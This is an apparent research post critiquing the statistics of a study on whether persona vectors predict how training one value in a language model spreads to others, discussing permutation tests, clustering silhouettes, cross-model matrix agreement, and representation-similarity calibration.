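Persona vectors could reach a correlation of 0.45 by capturing which particular values affect each other, such as medical and legal guidance, or by capturing only which values have wide influence or change easily. When entries that share a value correlate at 0.3, the effects of individual values make up 60% of the variance. If that were true of both matrices, a correlation of 0.75 between their value effects would produce the full 0.45 without any information about specific pairs.

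General effects seem to be large. In the DPO matrix for Qwen-3-8B, the average score was 0.33 for the targeted value, and the average size of the effect on other values was 0.18. SFT probably adds another general effect. The SFT runs started from base models that had never learned to act as assistants, so 5,000 examples of good answers would teach general assistant behaviour as well as the target value. This would raise adherence to the same values in every run, which is a column effect. It would also help to explain why SFT matrices agree so much better with one another than with DPO matrices. Researchers could check this by rescoring the SFT models with a different baseline, replacing the base models with the models that Liu and colleagues already gave value-neutral instruction training.

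Another candidate is a general tendency towards safe or unsafe answers. In *Where do LLM values come from?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels (2026) tried to predict how training data would change a model's ranking of 265 values. They gave each value a refusal score, the share of refusals among example answers that strongly favoured the value. In many leading models, this score was closely related to the ranking. Claude models tended to rank high-refusal values highly, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 tended to rank them low. Changes in the values were still somewhat related to the refusal score after the researchers rewrote the test to avoid refusals.

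The value vectors had a similar structure. Sun and colleagues found that two main directions explained much of their variation, one running from safe to unsafe values and the other from emotion to logic. Sometimes these few directions predicted changes slightly better than the full vectors did. They suggest that a simpler underlying factor may explain why their methods work. Sun and colleagues predicted the effects of training on whole datasets rather than on one value, but the same factor could affect both matrices in the study by Liu and colleagues.

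Row and column effects in a regression would remove only part of such a factor. Suppose each value has a position on a scale from unsafe to safe, and the entry for two values is the product of their positions. The entry is then positive for two safe values or two unsafe ones, and negative for a safe and an unsafe value. If the positions average zero, the matrix has no row or column effects. Two matrices of this kind would correlate at 0.45 if their lists of positions correlated at 0.67, so a single list of 66 numbers could again account for the whole result.

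A researcher with the data could separate these explanations in two steps:

1. Add row and column effects to the regression of generalization scores on persona similarity.
2. Add the product of the two values' refusal scores as another predictor, and test persona similarity with double semi-partialling.

Removing column effects could strengthen the relationship rather than weaken it. This would happen if some values change more easily than others and their cosines don't reflect this, because the column effects would then hide part of what persona vectors predict. If little of the relationship remained after both steps, a list of single-value scores would predict side effects about as well as persona vectors do.

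### What the choice of layer selects for

Each layer of a language model provides a different persona vector. Liu and colleagues chose the layer where adding the vector to the activations most improved adherence to the value on separate questions. This avoided the upward bias that would come from choosing the layer whose cosines best match the generalization matrix. They tried every second layer from 10 to 32 in Olmo-3-7B and from 10 to 36 in Qwen-3-8B, and chose layers 16 and 18 respectively. For the larger models, they used layers at the same relative depth.

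This procedure selects vectors that change a model's behaviour, without using the effects of training on other values. It could still favour persona vectors slightly over gradient representations, because the researchers used the persona vectors' best layer for both. The bias is probably small, since the persona-vector matrices at other layers correlated with the matrix at the chosen layer at more than 0.9 on average, except at the final layer in the Qwen models.

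Even choosing the best of 12 layers by its correlation with the generalization matrix would not have produced a result like 0.45. If the layers' chance errors correlate at 0.9, the best layer would exceed the average by only about 0.04. A researcher who did choose this way could correct the bias with the cross-validation that Schütt and colleagues recommend for models with adjustable parts. The researcher would choose the layer using some of the values, test it on pairs among the remaining values, and repeat this with different values held out each time. Schütt and colleagues use five rounds when there are at least 40 conditions, so 66 values would be enough for five.

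### Do similar values make training more robust?

Companies train models on many values at once, so Liu and colleagues tested whether a model holds to a set of values better when those values are similar. They trained Qwen-3-8B separately on 64 targets, each a set of six of the 49 values that have DPO data. They defined a target's coherence as the average cosine similarity across the 15 pairs of its six persona vectors.

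The robustness test used 300 conflict scenarios for each target. A response that violated the target was inserted into the conversation as if the model had written it, followed by a user's request to hear more. The robustness score is how often a model that had originally followed the target still did so. Coherence correlated with robustness at 0.43 (p = 5 × 10⁻⁴), while coherence computed from descriptions correlated at only 0.12 (p = 0.37).

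The p-value of 5 × 10⁻⁴ is about what the textbook formula gives for 64 independent observations. But with only 49 values, each value appears in about eight targets, and 56% of randomly drawn pairs of targets share at least one value. If training on admitting uncertainty makes a model unusually hard to sway, all the targets that contain this value will tend to score high. If the value's persona vector also resembles most others, the same targets will have high coherence.

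An extreme case shows how much this could matter. If both coherence and robustness were just sums of effects of single values, the standard deviation of a chance correlation for random targets would be

√(1/64 + 1/48) = 0.19

instead of 0.125, and the p-value for 0.43 would be about 0.02. The true figure is likely to be lower, because coherence also depends on specific pairs and robustness also varies between training runs. However, the targets were not random, and the most coherent ones may share more values than this calculation assumes.

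Joint relabelling offers a better test than either formula:

1. Keep the 64 targets and their robustness scores as they are.
2. Shuffle the names of the 49 values in the table of persona cosines, moving rows and columns together.
3. Recompute the coherence of every target from the relabelled table.
4. Correlate these coherences with the robustness scores.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 several thousand times, and compare the original correlation with the results.

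Two targets that share three values still share three after the shuffle, so the test accounts for the overlap. It assumes the 49 values are exchangeable, so families of similar values would again make it too lenient. Researchers could also remove one value at a time, along with the eight or so targets that contain it, to see whether the result depends on a few values. To test coherence itself, they should control for the average similarity of each target's values to all 49. Otherwise, a high correlation might mean only that some values are both typical and easy to hold to.

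The correlation also depends on how Liu and colleagues chose the targets. They drew 100,000 random sets of six values, divided nearly the whole range of coherence into four equal bins, and took 16 sets from each. This gave them many more very coherent and very incoherent targets than a random sample would. If coherence is roughly normally distributed among random sets, its standard deviation is about 1.5 times as large among the chosen targets. A correlation of 0.43 across the chosen targets would then correspond to about 0.30 across random ones.

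The comparison with descriptions is not quite fair, because the researchers spread the targets out by persona coherence, not description coherence. A significant result for only one of them also doesn't establish that they differ. Even with 64 independent targets, the gap between 0.43 and 0.12 would have a p-value of about 0.06 if the two kinds of coherence were unrelated, or 0.02 if they correlated at 0.3.

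Two other measures of robustness correlated more strongly with persona coherence, at 0.58 and 0.62. The result therefore doesn't depend on one way of scoring robustness, but all three measures come from the same 64 models, so the other two are not further replications. The main measure is the most conservative of the three because it adjusts for how well each model initially followed its target.

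### Scoring groups of values

Liu and colleagues also used the representations to sort values into groups. They measured the quality of a grouping by its silhouette. For each value, let a be its average distance to the others in its group, and b its average distance to the values in the nearest other group. The silhouette is the average of

(b − a) / max(a, b)

over all values. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart. Since its size also depends on how spread out the values are, the researchers made 2,000 random groupings with the same group sizes. They subtracted the average silhouette of these groupings from the real one and divided by their standard deviation. The result is the adjusted silhouette.

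Random groupings amount to shuffling the names of the values, so this correction accounts for the dependence between distances. It works as a significance test only if the grouping comes from other data. But when the researchers chose a clustering method, they computed the groups and the silhouettes from the same vectors. A clustering algorithm finds compact groups even where there are no real divisions. For example, 66 values spaced evenly around a circle have no clusters, but cutting the circle in half gives an adjusted silhouette of about 20.

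The published scores, averaged over groupings into two to eight groups, range from 6.5 to 25.5. Even the highest score is not evidence by itself that values form distinct groups. To show that, researchers would have to run the same algorithm on artificial data without clusters and compare the results. The scores also don't clearly favour one representation. Persona vectors score higher than behavioural embeddings with two clustering methods (25.5 against 24.5, and 24.8 against 22.8) but lower with the third (14.1 against 18.5).

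A second use of the adjusted silhouette is sounder. The researchers grouped the 266 values from *Values in the Wild* by their persona vectors in Olmo-3.1-32B-SFT and called the resulting four-part taxonomy ValueMap. They then checked whether, among the 49 trained values, those in the same group had similar rows in the generalization matrices. The groups came from persona vectors and the rows from measured behaviour, so random groupings are a suitable comparison. They ran the same test on the original *Values in the Wild* categories and on LitmusValues, which has 16 categories based on theories of human values.

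| Taxonomy | Pooled adjusted silhouette | Published 95% interval | Approximate one-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| ValueMap | 2.61 | ±0.13 | 0.005 |
| LitmusValues | 1.62 | ±0.17 | 0.05 |
| *Values in the Wild* | 0.95 | ±0.09 | 0.17 |

The p-values assume that the silhouette scores of random groupings are normally distributed. Counting how many of the 2,000 random groupings score at least as high as the real one would avoid that assumption. Still, ValueMap seems to capture something about how training effects spread.

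Liu and colleagues also describe the differences between ValueMap and the other taxonomies as generally significant. The intervals in the table support this only for the 49 trained values, because they account for error in the steerability scores but not for the choice of values. Each taxonomy's score is scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 under random grouping. If the scores of two taxonomies correlate at 0.5 when the names are shuffled, their difference also has a standard deviation of 1. In that case, chance would often produce a lead as large as ValueMap's 0.99 over LitmusValues, and its lead of 1.66 over *Values in the Wild* is not significant at the usual threshold. A paired bootstrap over values would show whether ValueMap is likely to do better on another list of values too.

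## Do different models share one structure of values?

A taxonomy built from one model's persona vectors is useful for other models only if they organise values in much the same way. Liu and colleagues report three results that suggest they do, and describe them as initial evidence for a value space common to different base models:

- Each of the eight combinations of base model and training method has its own persona-vector matrix for the 66 values. These matrices correlate with one another at 0.84 on average, and no correlation is below 0.75.
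- For the 266 values from *Values in the Wild*, the matrices from an Olmo model and a Qwen model have a Mantel ρ of 0.82.
- The eight generalization matrices correlate at 0.76 on average, so the effects of training also spread in similar ways.

However, when the researchers sorted the 266 values into clusters, the Olmo and Qwen models gave quite different groups. The adjusted Rand index between the two groupings is only 0.24. This index starts from the number of pairs of values that share a cluster in both groupings, and compares it with the number expected by chance:

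(observed − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The adjusted Rand index is 1 for identical groupings and 0 on average for random ones. If both groupings had four equally large clusters, an index of 0.24 would mean that 43% of the pairs that share a cluster in one model also share one in the other, compared with 25% by chance.

### How the matrices can agree when the clusters differ

Two matrices can be identical and still give different clusters. Suppose 264 values lie evenly around a circle and two models arrange them identically, so the matrix correlation is 1. Cutting the circle into four equal arcs gives four clusters, but nothing determines where the cuts should go. If the cuts for one model fall halfway between the cuts for the other, the adjusted Rand index is only 0.33. Real matrices differ slightly, which is enough to move the cuts when values form a continuum. The published silhouette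 scores don't show that values form distinct groups, so this explanation is plausible.

Models may also share the broad arrangement of values but differ in the details. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, found this pattern for characters that a model can play. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, answer questions as each of 275 characters, such as a consultant, a bard or a ghost. They averaged the activations for each character, subtracted the overall average, and found the directions along which the characters varied most. The main direction ran from fantastical characters to ones that resemble an AI assistant, and the characters' positions along it correlated above 0.92 between every pair of models. For the second direction, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama but below 0.61 between Gemma and either one. For the third,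 it was 0.56 between Qwen and Llama and close to zero between Gemma and either one.

A matrix correlation depends mostly on the directions with the most variation, so it can be high even when models agree only on those. Cluster boundaries also depend on directions with less variation, so they can still differ between models. The correlation of 0.82 is compatible with such differences, because the ranks in one matrix explain only about two-thirds of the variance in the ranks of the other.

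To find out whether the models differ, researchers could repeat the clustering within one model, using new prompts and responses. If two sets of clusters from Olmo also had an index of about 0.24, the low index between Olmo and Qwen would reflect unstable clusters. If they had an index of 0.8, Olmo and Qwen would differ in how they group values. The same repetition would give a noise ceiling for the matrix correlation. Liu and colleagues don't report one, so it is unclear how close the correlation of 0.84 comes to it.

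### What a significant correlation leaves open

The matrix correlations are far too high to be due to chance. With the illustrative standard deviation of 0.076 for unrelated 66-value matrices, a correlation of 0.84 is 11 standard deviations from zero. But the strong null hypothesis was never plausible here, because both models learned from human text and received the same prompts, and rejecting it doesn't explain why the matrices match.

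If one common factor accounted for the whole match, its correlations with the two matrices would have to multiply to 0.84, which means about 0.92 with each if they were equal. Those are high correlations for a single factor to reach, but several factors together could account for the match.

Shared wording may explain why different models' value similarity matrices look alike. In *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022) showed that similar inputs can make even random networks look alike. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of an image-recognition network, then compared their first layers on 20 images. The random networks had a CKA (a measure of similarity) of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the original network and a version fine-tuned on similar images. Images that looked alike produced similar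 activations whatever the weights were. The team then used regression to remove the similarities between the images themselves from both networks' similarity matrices. This lowered the CKA to 0.43 for the random networks and 0.72 for the trained ones, so the trained pair now scored higher, as one would expect.

For values, the same control would remove the similarity between descriptions, and between prompts, from both persona-vector matrices. The descriptions alone probably explain little. If their similarities correlated at 0.3 with each matrix, removing them would lower the correlation between the matrices only from 0.84 to 0.82. A stricter control is to randomize the weights of two language models, give both the same prompts and responses, and compute their persona vectors. Any agreement between the resulting matrices would come from the text. The effect may be smaller for persona vectors,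 because they come from the middle of the model and Cui and colleagues found the problem mainly in early layers.

A separate concern is that Liu and colleagues used one outside model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to write the instructions that told each base model to support or oppose a value, and a smaller Gemini model to filter the responses. If Gemini's instructions treated political reticence as a formal tone, the vectors for that value would contain formality in every model. To test this, researchers could have another company's model write a second set of prompts, then correlate the Olmo matrix from one set with the Qwen matrix from the other. If that correlation were still about 0.84, the choice of prompt writer would not explain the agreement.

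There is some evidence that the same model can give different results when only the material changes. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) measured the direction in Qwen3-32B that separates its usual assistant persona from other characters. Two independent runs in English gave directions with a cosine of 0.969. Directions measured in 30 other languages had an average cosine of 0.743 with the English one, ranging from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. The Swahili measurements were noisier, but two Swahili runs still had a cosine of 0.886 with each other. Translation is a bigger change than a new set of English prompts, and the paper compared single directions rather than similarity matrices.

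Different models can also look alike because they are tested on the same text. Lu and colleagues found that the main directions for characters were nearly identical in Gemma's base model and its assistant version. They suggest that the base model had already learned these directions from its training text. But they gave the base model responses that the assistant version had written, so part of the match may come from those responses.

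A common average direction could also produce agreement, because it creates value effects. If the same values stand out in both models, these effects match even if the models agree on nothing else. Subtracting each model's average persona vector and recomputing the cosines controls for this. But value effects alone could not explain the agreement unless they were very large. If they made up 60% of the variance in both matrices and matched perfectly, the parts specific to each pair of values would still have to correlate at 0.6 for the overall correlation to reach 0.84.

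Comparisons between models need a control for families of similar values, because any competent model should represent medical and legal guidance similarly. Researchers can merge each family into one value and recompute the correlation between the models' similarity matrices. They can also compute the correlation separately for pairs of values within the same family and pairs from different families. High agreement between models on pairs from different families would be more informative, because those similarities are harder to predict from the names of the values.

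Agreement that remained after all four controls could still come from similar training text. Whether that counts against a shared structure depends on the claim. A developer who wants to apply one model's taxonomy to another needs only the agreement, regardless of its cause. Someone who claims that any capable model must organise values this way would have to test models trained on very different text.

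Low agreement would also be hard to interpret. According to *Contravariance Theory* (2026), networks that perform the same task can have very different similarity matrices, because parts of the activations irrelevant to the task can dominate the comparison. A drop in the correlation after one of these controls would therefore not prove that the models treat values differently in practice.

### Width, depth and calibration

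Measures of similarity between networks can also be high for purely mathematical reasons. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined this problem in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. The hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024, is that neural networks converge on a common representation of reality as they grow. Part of the evidence was that the representations of captions in more capable language models were more similar to vision models' representations of the matching images.

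Width, the number of values in each activation vector, inflates some measures. Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to one another. A table of their dot products therefore has large entries on the diagonal, where each vector meets itself, and relatively small ones elsewhere. CKA includes the diagonal, so two unrelated tables of this kind look alike. For two unrelated sets of n random vectors with d numbers each, it is about

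d / (d + n)

With 1,024 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, this gives 0.5, and with 8,192 numbers each, it gives 0.89. A wider model can therefore score higher without having learned more in common with the other model.

When researchers compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, deeper models get inflated scores because they have more pairs of layers that could match by chance. Two models with 24 and 32 layers have 768 pairs. If their chance scores were independent and normally distributed, the highest would be about three standard deviations above the average. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

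The solution that Gröger and colleagues propose is to calibrate each score by permutation:

1. Compute the score s for the real data.
2. Shuffle the items in one model, so that captions no longer match their images, and recompute the score. Repeat this at least 200 times.
3. Find the threshold τ that only about 5% of the scores exceed.
4. Report (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or zero if s is below τ.

A raw score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, while a perfect score stays at 1. If the reported score is the best over all layers, the researcher must apply each shuffle to every layer and take the best score again. Calibrating the layers one at a time and then choosing the best would still inflate the result.

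They applied this to 204 pairings of a language model with a vision model, using 1,024 images with captions. For each measure, they correlated the similarity score with the language model's capability:

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a correction for bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Share of ten nearest neighbours in common | 0.85 | 0.84 |

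The trend mostly disappeared for measures of overall geometry but remained for nearest neighbours. A further test of exact local distances found no agreement beyond chance for most pairings. Gröger and colleagues conclude that networks are becoming more alike in which items they place close together, but not in how close they place them, and call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis. The 204 pairings involve only twelve language models from three families, so the correlations in the table are less precise than they would be with 204 independent pairings.

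All 204 pairings were significantly similar by both kinds of measure, so significance tests could not distinguish the trend that survived calibration from those that mostly disappeared.

Most of these faults don't apply to the correlations between value matrices. A matrix correlation leaves out the diagonal, and in simulations by Gröger and colleagues its chance level stayed near zero at every width. The choice of layer isn't a problem either, because Liu and colleagues chose layers by how well the vectors steered the model, not by how well two models matched. With a standard deviation of 0.076, the threshold would be about 0.125, and calibration would lower the correlation only from 0.84 to 0.82.

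The width problem would be severe if researchers used ordinary CKA to compare persona vectors directly. Two unrelated sets of 66 random vectors, each vector containing 4,096 numbers, would have a CKA of about 0.98. Real persona vectors vary along fewer directions, which would lower this figure, but the comparison would still need calibration or a correction for bias.

Calibration doesn't correct for similarity due to shared wording, prompts or families of values. Shuffling the values breaks all these connections at once, so the threshold reflects only the similarity expected between unrelated matrices. Gröger and colleagues note that grouped items require restricted shuffles, and the same applies to families of values.

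Their nearest-neighbour measure would be useful for values. For each of the 266 values, researchers could find the ten closest values in Olmo and in Qwen and count how many appear on both lists. Two unrelated models would share 3.8% of these neighbours on average. Unlike the adjusted Rand index, this measure doesn't depend on how a clustering algorithm groups the values. It is also practical because a developer training a model on one value mostly wants to know which others are closest to it.

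### Four base models are a small sample

A claim about models in general needs enough models to support it, just as a claim about values needs enough values. The eight set-ups in the study by Liu and colleagues come from only four base models, two from each family. Eight set-ups form 28 pairs, and each set-up appears in seven of them, so the 28 correlations are not independent. Averaging the published correlations by type of pair gives:

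| Two set-ups with | Pairs | Persona-vector matrices | Generalization matrices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same method, same model family | 4 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Same method, different families | 8 | 0.86 | 0.91 |
| Different methods, same base model | 4 | 0.86 | 0.65 |
| Different methods, different base models | 12 | 0.81 | 0.65 |

For generalization matrices, the training method seems to matter much more than the model. Correlations are at least 0.87 within a method and at most 0.69 across methods. Matrices from set-ups with the same base model but different methods correlate no more strongly than those from set-ups with different base models.

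A permutation test of this difference shuffles the method labels and recomputes the gap between the average correlation within methods and the average across them. The observed gap is 0.91 − 0.65, or 0.26. There are 70 ways to label four of the eight set-ups DPO and the other four SFT, but swapping the two labels gives the same groups, so only 35 splits are distinct. Every correlation within a method is higher than every correlation across methods, so the observed split has the largest gap of the 35, and the p-value is 1/35, or 0.029.

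This test ignores the design of the study. Liu and colleagues trained every base model with both methods, so each method has one set-up per base model. Most of the 35 splits don't preserve this pairing. Some, for example, give both Olmo-3-7B set-ups the same label. If matrices from one base model resembled each other, those splits would have different gaps for a reason unrelated to the method. Under the null hypothesis that the method makes no difference, only the two labels within a base model can be exchanged. Four base models allow 2⁴ = 16 such arrangements, which form eight distinct splits. The actual split still has the largest gap, but the p-value is now 1/8, or 0.125.

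The base model makes no visible difference across methods in these data, but choosing the free shuffle for that reason would undermine the p-value, because the choice of test would depend on the results. The restricted test would need six base models to reach a p-value of 1/32, since five would give only 1/16.

A p-value of 1/8 is the lowest this design allows, so it doesn't mean the difference is small or doubtful. For these four base models, the difference is much larger than the variation within either group of correlations. The p-value only limits what the study can establish about other models.

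The difference may not come from the training algorithm, because SFT and DPO used different data and started from different versions of each base model. Qwen-3.6-27B generated the single set of SFT examples used for all four base models, wrote the test scenarios and scored the responses, so its quirks could have affected all eight matrices. Researchers could separate these influences by generating a second set of SFT examples with another model and having a different model score the responses. If matrices from the two sets of examples agreed at only 0.65, the data would matter more than the method.

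The persona-vector matrices show a much smaller gap between methods, with agreement of 0.87 within a method and 0.82 across methods. These matrices come from the models before training on any value, so their agreement does little to predict how differently the effects of the two kinds of training will spread.

Comparing model families is even harder. The persona-vector matrices of two models agree slightly better when the models come from the same family. For the starting models for DPO, the correlations are 0.92 and 0.93 within families and 0.88 to 0.90 between them. For the starting models for SFT, they are 0.87 within both families and 0.82 to 0.86 between them. In both sets, every within-family correlation is higher than every between-family one, but four models can be split into two pairs in only three ways, so the p-value of a permutation test cannot fall below 1/3. Each family also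 has one smaller and one larger model. If each pair must keep that balance, only two pairings are possible and the minimum p-value is 1/2.

With two families of two base models each, researchers can therefore describe the pattern but cannot get a significant result. Testing four models from each family could give a p-value as low as 1/35, but only for a difference between Olmo and Qwen. To show that related models agree better in general, researchers need more families. Eight models, two from each of four families, can be paired in 105 ways, so the p-value could fall below 0.01.

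### A study with 38 models

In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) treated models as the units in a much larger comparison. They asked whether two models are less likely to give the same wrong answer when their writing differs more. This matters when models check one another's work, since a shared error can go unnoticed.

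One study collected about 190,000 responses from 38 models to 100 open-ended prompts and measured how well each pair of models' responses compressed together. Texts with common patterns compress better together than apart. The researchers then scrambled the order of the bytes in every response and repeated the measurement to find how much of the result came from length and the mix of characters alone. They used the remainder as a diversity score. On ten families of test questions, they correlated this score with how often two models chose the same wrong answer, corrected for chance. They controlled for the difference in meaning between the responses, the two models' average accuracy and the gap between their accuracies. The average partial Spearman correlation was −0.216, so more diverse pairs shared somewhat fewer errors.

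The 38 models form 703 pairs, and each model belongs to 37 of them. Tieman and Markou used the additive model to estimate the effect of this overlap. Effects of single models accounted for 59% of the variance in the ranks of the diversity score and 61% to 85% of the variance in shared errors. These percentages imply that pairs with a model in common have a correlation of about 0.29 for the diversity ranks and 0.31 to 0.43 for shared errors. The correlation of 0.3 assumed for the value matrices is therefore realistic for at least one kind of data on language models. For an ordinary correlation, the 703 pairs would provide only about as much information as 70 to 95 independent pairs, and chance results would have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.12 instead of 0.04.

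Tieman and Markou therefore bootstrapped models instead of pairs, and recomputed the partial correlation 2,000 times for each family of questions. The intervals excluded zero for only four of the ten families. The jackknife gave intervals of nearly the same width. In 300 simulations with no real association, the bootstrap interval excluded zero 3.0% of the time, which is close to the intended 5% or slightly conservative.

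Tieman and Markou computed the headline interval for the average correlation, from −0.309 to −0.122, only from the variation between the ten families of questions. All ten estimates use the same 38 models and the same diversity scores, so a chance feature of that set of models could affect all of them. The interval therefore suits a claim about new questions for these models. For a claim about new models, the researchers could average the ten correlations within each bootstrap draw of models and take the interval from those averages.

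The models also come from only 20 providers, and models from the same provider may resemble each other. Resampling whole providers instead of single models would account for this, just as resampling whole families of values accounts for resemblance among related values.

Removing the effects of individual models from both the diversity score and the shared errors made the average correlation slightly stronger, at −0.257. The association therefore seems to reflect how pairs of models relate to each other, not just a few models that are unusual in every comparison. The same adjustment would be useful when measuring agreement between value matrices, because one model with poor example responses would lower every correlation that involves it.

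A similar study of values is feasible because persona vectors don't require training a model on each value. With 38 open models, researchers would have 703 matrix correlations, one for each pair of models. They could test whether models agree more when they have the same developer, a similar size or similar training text. They would need to resample both models and values, and use prompts from more than one writer.
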